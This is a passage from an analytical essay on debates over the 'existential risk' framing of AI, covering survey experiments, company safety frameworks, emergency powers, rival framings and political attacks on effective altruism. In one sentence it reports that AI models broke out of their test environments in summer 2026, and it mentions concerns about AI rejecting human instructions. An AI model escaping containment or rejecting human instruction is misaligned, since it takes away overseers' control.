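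Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In two of the experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

If these headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The only result that favours the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this just missed the usual standard of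 statistical significance. They measured impact again in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, and found no significant effect. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Some defenders of AI warnings thought this settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* take attention away from present problems.

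The cautious version is right, because the experiments measured the effect of five headlines on people who had just read them. Years of news coverage might have a larger effect. New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% to 17% between 2022 and 2023. Those figures don't show whether the same people became less worried about bias.

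A finding about public concern also can't show how talk of extinction affects funding. Someone who rates two dangers separately can give both nine out of ten, but an official with money for one new research centre has to choose. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, preventing extinction became a lower priority once people had to rank it against other issues. Research money also depends on a few foundations, companies and government agencies, whose staff may react differently from volunteers in an online survey. To find out whether talk of extinction had reduced funding for research on present harms, someone would have to follow those funders' budgets over time and estimate what they would have funded otherwise.

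### What companies count as severe harm

Many AI companies publish frameworks that typically list dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches each ability. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks largely cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

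Most of the companies' frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black people who apply for jobs or housing without the company being required to act. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale", which requires a review by an ethics committee, and the Canadian company Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

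The frameworks omit discrimination for a practical reason. They are designed for abilities that appear as models improve, whereas even a crude program can discriminate, and in many countries discrimination law already applies to an employer who uses one. But a company could easily set a threshold for results as well as for abilities, for instance by promising to withdraw a model that rejected Black applicants noticeably more often than equally qualified white ones.

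The omission matters more when governments build on the frameworks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction, and it involves no view about posthumans or the distant future. But the words "single incident" reflect a judgement about which harms deserve special treatment. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. If a program like that caused 60 deaths over five years, the toll would exceed the law's threshold, but it would not count as a catastrophe because the deaths did not happen in a single incident.

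Silva and Oduro also think the frameworks influence research by determining which tests companies need and therefore which work gets funded. Their figures give this little support, since only 11 of the safety papers were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, though companies may do most of that testing themselves.

Concern with catastrophe has not taken over all regulation, since the European Union's AI Act pays particular attention to high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The vocabulary may have had more influence on which remedies its users considered. *Democratising Risk* criticises *The Precipice* for recommending research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping the technology, and *Future Proof*, a report for British policymakers, for repeating the advice. Cremer and Kemp suspect that people who regard technological maturity as humanity's goal find it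 hard to take a ban seriously. They point out that governments have given up technologies before. A 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam, and seems to have curtailed further research. Yet Yudkowsky, who shares the transhumanist hopes, later demanded a worldwide halt, so the vocabulary does not commit people to building the technology.

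### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp's greatest fear is that governments will do too much. They use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a threat does harm of its own, and they think existential risk would be a perfect excuse for leaders who want to escape legal limits. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of its provisions supported mass surveillance for years. Nuclear weapons are an even closer precedent, because they could kill a large part of humanity. The United States responded by giving the president alone the power to launch them and by building a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic control.

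Such measures may not even work. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disasters. This is only a correlation, and governments that are coping badly may be more likely to use such powers. But it counts against the assumption that suspending the normal rules saves lives.

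Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers the possibility that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, cities would not last long, even if only one person in a million wanted to make one. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, that the world is vulnerable because police forces cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, and because no global authority can reliably solve the gravest conflicts between states. One way to fill the gap in policing would be to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor with the help of AI.

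Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call this his "preferred solution". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's paper, points out that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government. He says that protection against such technologies is a considerable reason in favour of these measures, but that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. The essay's author accepted the correction. However, the paper's summary for policymakers says that some scenarios would require worldwide surveillance *before* anyone had invented the technology. An official who read only the summary could think Bostrom's position is much simpler than it is.

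In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry explain why the wording might matter. They draw on the theory of "securitisation" from security studies, which describes how presenting an issue as an existential threat to something precious justifies exceptional measures to protect it. What is protected has usually been a nation, and they are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed that it be humanity instead.

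Hobson and Corry see two difficulties with this. First, somebody has to speak for humanity, and powerful states may present their own interests as everyone's, as empires once did in the name of civilisation. Second, a threat is direct and close, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. A country can defeat an invading army and then lift its emergency measures, but it can never be sure that nobody anywhere will build a dangerous machine. Measures against a risk could therefore spread further and last longer. Hobson and Corry argue from theory and do not examine a case in which a government seized power over AI in this way, so they show how it might happen but not how likely it is.

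The danger they describe does not depend on transhumanism or on counting future lives. In Bostrom's paper, a disaster that killed 15% of the world's population would count as devastation, and the Patriot Act followed attacks that killed about 3,000 people. A government that wanted emergency powers could use the warning that AI might kill everyone now alive just as effectively as a warning about lost potential. Replacing "existential risk" with "extinction risk", as some critics recommend, would remove one of the few safeguards in the older term, because the standard definition counts a surveillance state that nobody could ever remove as an existential catastrophe in itself.

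The longtermist numbers make abuse easier to justify, because a leader who counted 10⁵⁸ future lives could defend almost any loss of freedom that reduced existential risk even very slightly.

Much also depends on how governments act on a warning. New Humanist argues that laws on AI should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope, and reversible. Britain and the United States both set up their AI safety institutes without a vote in Parliament or Congress, although at first the institutes could only make recommendations. The European Parliament did approve the EU's AI Act, which requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date that would force lawmakers to decide whether to renew it.

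## Are the critics and the rival framings any more neutral?

Critics of the "existential risk" framing usually offer another way of describing AI. Some start from discrimination and exploitation, some from the history of ordinary technologies, and some from the slow decay of institutions. Others see delay in developing AI as the danger. These framings also reflect values and have their own histories, and any test that counts against "existential risk" should apply equally to them.

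### Present harms and justice

Researchers in AI ethics hold that AI is already harming people, and that those with the least power suffer most. Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind this work as egalitarian or prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to people who are worse off. They describe the values behind alignment research as mainly utilitarian. If a medical program could save either 1,000 patients from the general population or 900 from its poorest tenth, a utilitarian would save the 1,000, while a prioritarian might save the 900, and both would be making a value judgment.

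The word "fairness" also hides choices. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The program's makers replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for either race.

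Both sides could be right. Suppose a program assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, the program flags 80% of the people who are later rearrested, and 80% of its flags are correct. That means it flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, 4 of them wrongly. The false flags fall on 10 of the 50 people in group A who weren't rearrested, or 20%, but on only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and more data won't settle that.

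Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, criticise papers that tried to make such predictions fairer without asking why police and courts treat Black communities as more criminal. They trace the problem partly to Western philosophers, who looked for principles that would hold at any time and place and took the white Western man as their standard human being. They argue that AI ethics inherited both habits, and would rather draw on Black feminism, the ethics of care, and African and Asian traditions. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), draws on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy, and puts relationships ahead of detached rationality.

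Birhane and colleagues also assessed 526 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Only 52% dealt with concrete uses of AI or particular people, and 40% never mentioned that a system might affect some groups worse than others, though that share fell from 61% to 29% over the period. Their scoring scheme also reflects values. They rated a paper "inadequate" if, among other faults, it was "anti-equity", and they gave that rating to a mathematical model of affirmative action that set past injustice aside. Two people scored nearly every paper and seldom disagreed, but they followed guidelines the team had written together. Their agreement shows that the scheme is consistent, but an opponent of affirmative action could still reject it.

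None of this makes the harms any less real. A health program that refers too few Black patients for extra care does the same harm whether the researcher who discovered the problem drew on Kant or African philosophy.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think its effects could be large but gradual. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace, however fast laboratories improve it, which would leave people time to respond. They recommend making society resilient to many kinds of shock, and they oppose drastic measures such as limiting who may build powerful models.

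"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, states openly that "normal" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. Evidence can refute the description and the prediction, but accepting the prescription also depends on how much someone fears concentrated power relative to a late response to a real danger. In terms of the dam example, Narayanan and Kapoor think a false alarm would be very harmful.

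Their ideas come from economic history and from research on how innovations spread. These are respectable sources, but historians can study only technologies that humanity has survived. The essay also appeared more than a year before AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Those incidents count against the hope that familiar security methods will keep AI under control, though they don't show that businesses will adopt it quickly.

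### A catastrophe that builds up

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. For example, fabricated news might destroy trust in elections while automated attacks weaken banks and lost jobs strain public finances. A drought that a healthy society would have survived could then start failures that spread from one system to the next.

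If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that ethicists study could cause the disaster that safety researchers fear, so the two groups would have good reason to work together. But the hypothesis is no more neutral about the future than Ord's definition, because it keeps Ord's end state of extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. It describes a different path to that end state and leaves "potential" undefined.

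Kasirzadeh's account may also disappoint people who care mainly about justice. A woman who loses a job offer to a biased program has a complaint even if society stays stable, and people should take it seriously whether or not it is a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh also leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and without them it is hard to distinguish a dangerous accumulation of harms from the ordinary troubles of any decade.

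### Delay as the danger

Accelerationists believe that slowing AI down would lead to more deaths, less wealth or less power. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen called preventable deaths that result from slowing AI down "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as a direct rejection of effective altruists' caution.

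Fortune (2025) identified David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as the accelerationists' leader in Washington, where the argument is mostly about China. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation warns that America will lose its technological edge, and the prosperity it brings, if movements like effective altruism set the pace. This version makes the obvious value judgement that the United States ought to lead, which a reader in Shanghai has no reason to accept and a reader in Brussels may have only a weak reason to.

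CounterPunch, a left-wing magazine hostile to the whole industry, traces accelerationism to the English philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that capitalism leads inevitably to superintelligent AI. Land, who wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," seems far less troubled by human extinction than Bostrom, and Andreessen's manifesto lists him as one of its "patron saints". This disreputable origin doesn't refute accelerationism. Many people who want faster progress have never read Land, and whether a year's delay would lead to more deaths depends on what AI can do for medicine.

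### The same accusation from left and right

In September 2026 the US government adopted the argument from origins. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that a Defense Department account had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Under Secretary Emil Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. According to Mathur, another post on 16 September promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The Economist quoted that post in a leader, which Hindustan Times carries as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*.

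Writers on the left were investigating the same people. In Prospect, Philip Ball accused the technology companies of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most of us cannot understand. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo coined the term "REL nexus" for the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists he kept coming across. Maréchal believes the "cult of AI" wants a world in which most people are superfluous, and joins others in calling its outlook "technofascism". Two days after the second Pentagon post, Torres called effective altruism a dangerous cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

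The right-wing newsletter Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* also calls the movement a cult and, citing Peter Singer's views on newborn babies, places it close to eugenics. Other critics examine the movement's funding, including Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) on the left and DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* on the right. Sacks accuses the companies of trying to write rules that favour them. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) shares that worry but calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed.

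| | Critics on the left | Critics on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a cult" | Maréchal, Torres | Dossier |
| "It resembles eugenics" | Torres, Wallens | Dossier |
| "Follow the money" | Jacobin | DataRepublican |
| "The companies want to write the rules" | Noah | Sacks |
| What should happen | A moratorium (Torres), or rules that the companies do not control (Noah) | No new federal regulator (Sacks) |

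The critics make the same accusations but propose nearly opposite remedies. Their policies must therefore depend on something other than the movement's origins, such as whether they trust governments or want the technology at all. The Economist's editorial says that opponents of "AI doomerism" find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". It also criticises effective altruists, and warns that a small group that trusts only itself with a powerful technology may pursue a single, fatally wrong objective.

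Accusations about origins can also become impossible to answer. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asks whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, might be the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists began. Kremer runs Humans First, a campaign that had called for careful regulation of AI. Because the article allows that she may be "unwitting", nothing she says about her own beliefs could refute the suggestion. Readers can still judge whether the rules proposed in her group's letter are sensible.

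Defenders sometimes make the opposite mistake. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, answers the Pentagon by pointing to the hundreds of thousands of lives that donations to effective charities should save. This answers well a White House memo that, according to Singer, accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". But the effectiveness of these charities does not make the movement's forecasts about AI more reliable, because someone can be excellent at choosing malaria charities and still be wrong about superintelligence.

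### Do companies gain by frightening people?

Some critics also trace talk of extinction to self-interest, arguing that AI companies use it to make their products sound powerful and to persuade governments to adopt rules that suit them. Bristow and colleagues add that the media benefit too, since stories about doom attract readers, and that well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote the companies' interests.

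Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. A month later, the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars was turning the public against AI.

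Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how capture might work. An audit is a fixed cost, so one that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it brings in $20 billion, but 40% of a startup's if it brings in $50 million. This is a serious objection to some laws, but it depends on how lawmakers write them. A rule that covered only the largest models would spare most startups, but not a startup that tried to train a model as large as Anthropic's.

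The column also traces the funding behind the publicity for Coxon. The first three accounts to spread the resignation post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The column wrongly names Dustin Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first major funding round, which Tallinn led, but it is right that some of Anthropic's investors also pay for campaigns to regulate it. They may want rules that keep competitors out, or they may be afraid of the technology. Tallinn told reporters that he was "completely terrified" of the industry's direction and had invested for that reason, though Mathur notes that Tallinn could make billions when Anthropic goes public.

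If warnings of extinction were mainly a sales technique, companies would make them only when doing so was profitable. The record is mixed. A company can advertise powerful AI without warning of extinction, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes a $100 million political fund whose first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. The fund's backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so part of the industry was paying to defeat the kind of law that the warnings are supposedly meant to bring about.

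The warnings have not made the companies popular in Washington either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) calls the industry's leaders a "monumental political liability". In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had looked too dangerous in testing, which must have cost it sales.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence of sincerity. The company risked a $200 million contract by refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but neither use has much to do with extinction. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* adds that Anthropic had just loosened its own safety framework because of commercial competition. The company seems willing to lose money for some principles but not others.

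In a 13 September post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them, because they dominate the most advanced AI. If they refuse, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Wallens makes a similar point from the left, asking why companies that expect human extinction do not shut their systems down.

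It is a fair challenge to people who say the danger is extreme, but it would not prove what Sacks wants it to. A cynical company would keep going, and so might a frightened one that expected its rivals to overtake it, so we can infer little about which kind a company is from its decision to continue. Sacks himself accepts that China is unlikely to join an agreement. He also points out that the companies would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A company that has publicly predicted such disasters will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen one, so in this respect the warnings work against its interests.

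The argument from interest fails most clearly for people who sell no AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has no business that a costly audit regime would protect. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to everyone in the AI race, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Even the article in which Torres attacks effective altruism includes an appeal for 97 more paying subscribers. It would be silly to reject Torres's argument because of that appeal, and equally silly for Hinton's critics to reject his because he has become famous for it.

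Interests matter more when someone proposes a particular remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and suggests a group like METR, a non-profit that tests models. Sacks objects that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Anyone can check this against METR's funding and its employees' careers, and the answer would matter to lawmakers regardless of whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million.

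Sacks has expressed fears about superintelligence that Yudkowsky could largely share. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that the companies had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. More recently he has said that his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

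### One ancestry, opposite conclusions

Effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology. Many now want to slow AI down, but they probably sped it up by creating more laboratories, according to The Economist's leader. Rationalists also work on both sides, and some who learned from Yudkowsky's website build the models he wants to stop.

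Suppose that 50 of 100 members of these movements want to build superintelligence soon and 50 want to stop it, and that 100 outsiders with an opinion are also evenly split. Knowing that someone belongs to the movements would then not help you predict which side they are on. But if 95 of the members expect superintelligence within 20 years, compared with 30 of the outsiders, membership would be a very good predictor of that belief.

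Critics who argue from the concept's origins should therefore focus on what the two sides share. Shared origins cannot explain why Yudkowsky wants to stop and Amodei wants to continue, but they may explain why both think that machines could soon surpass us. Since both may have learned this from the same books, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion.

Witnesses from other backgrounds are more valuable. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported in 2026 that a new model had led Trump administration officials to reconsider AI safety, a year after they had treated it with near contempt. Neither their background nor their political interests gave any reason to expect this change. The evidence is still modest, because Trump was again calling the danger a hoax by September, and the officials may have been more worried about hackers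 than about extinction.

### Words that opponents could share

Bristow and colleagues show how the usual labels favour one side or the other. "Near-term" suggests that people who worry about discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will be with us for decades. "Long-term" makes people sound far-sighted even when the disaster they fear might arrive within ten years. "Safety" can imply that a wrongful arrest is not a safety problem for the person arrested. Calling a biased credit score "misaligned" makes an injustice sound like a technical fault.

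Their glossary defines contested words loosely and notes where the two camps use them differently. Forecasters could similarly report a separate probability for each outcome. Suppose a panel puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 3%, the chance of a permanent and miserable dictatorship at 5%, and the chance that humanity permanently gives up advanced technology but lives contentedly at 4%, and that these outcomes don't overlap. Bostrom would probably add all three and report an existential risk of 12%. Someone who sees nothing tragic in a simple life would report 8%, and someone interested only in extinction would report 3%. If the panel publishes only the 12%, readers with either of the other views can't work out their own figure.

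A forecast should also specify its period and what it assumes people will do. Hubinger gave an outcome and a deadline, but "above 10%" could mean the danger if companies carry on as they are, or the danger after accounting for the chance that governments step in. A reader deciding whether to support a new law needs to know which one it means.

Where the dispute is about facts, Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents work together to identify which assumptions divide them, then agree on an experiment that would change one side's mind. The researchers also ask people to say when they agree with a rival camp. An ethicist who admits that some recent progress in AI is real will persuade other ethicists more easily than an executive could.

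Bristow and colleagues suggest public deliberation for disputes about values. Their examples include a German citizens' jury on AI research and the Collective Intelligence Project's "Alignment Assemblies", which gather public views on how AI should behave. A jury can consider how much evidence should justify a ban, or which futures would be intolerable, though it cannot determine whether a machine will escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to prefer policies that people with very different values could accept.

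The organisers of such a jury would have considerable power over the result. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues showed how much the form of a question can change people's priorities, and a briefing that described only one framing could easily have a similar effect. OpenAI has funded experiments in democratic input to AI, perhaps out of generosity, but a jury would have good reason to ask who wrote its questions.

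Better definitions would probably not satisfy Birhane and colleagues. They distrust the idea that society can be described neutrally, and think that abstract talk of fairness suits people whom AI systems seldom harm. They praise one project that built a toolkit for auditing AI systems. Its designers brought in community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation while they were still deciding what the toolkit should do.
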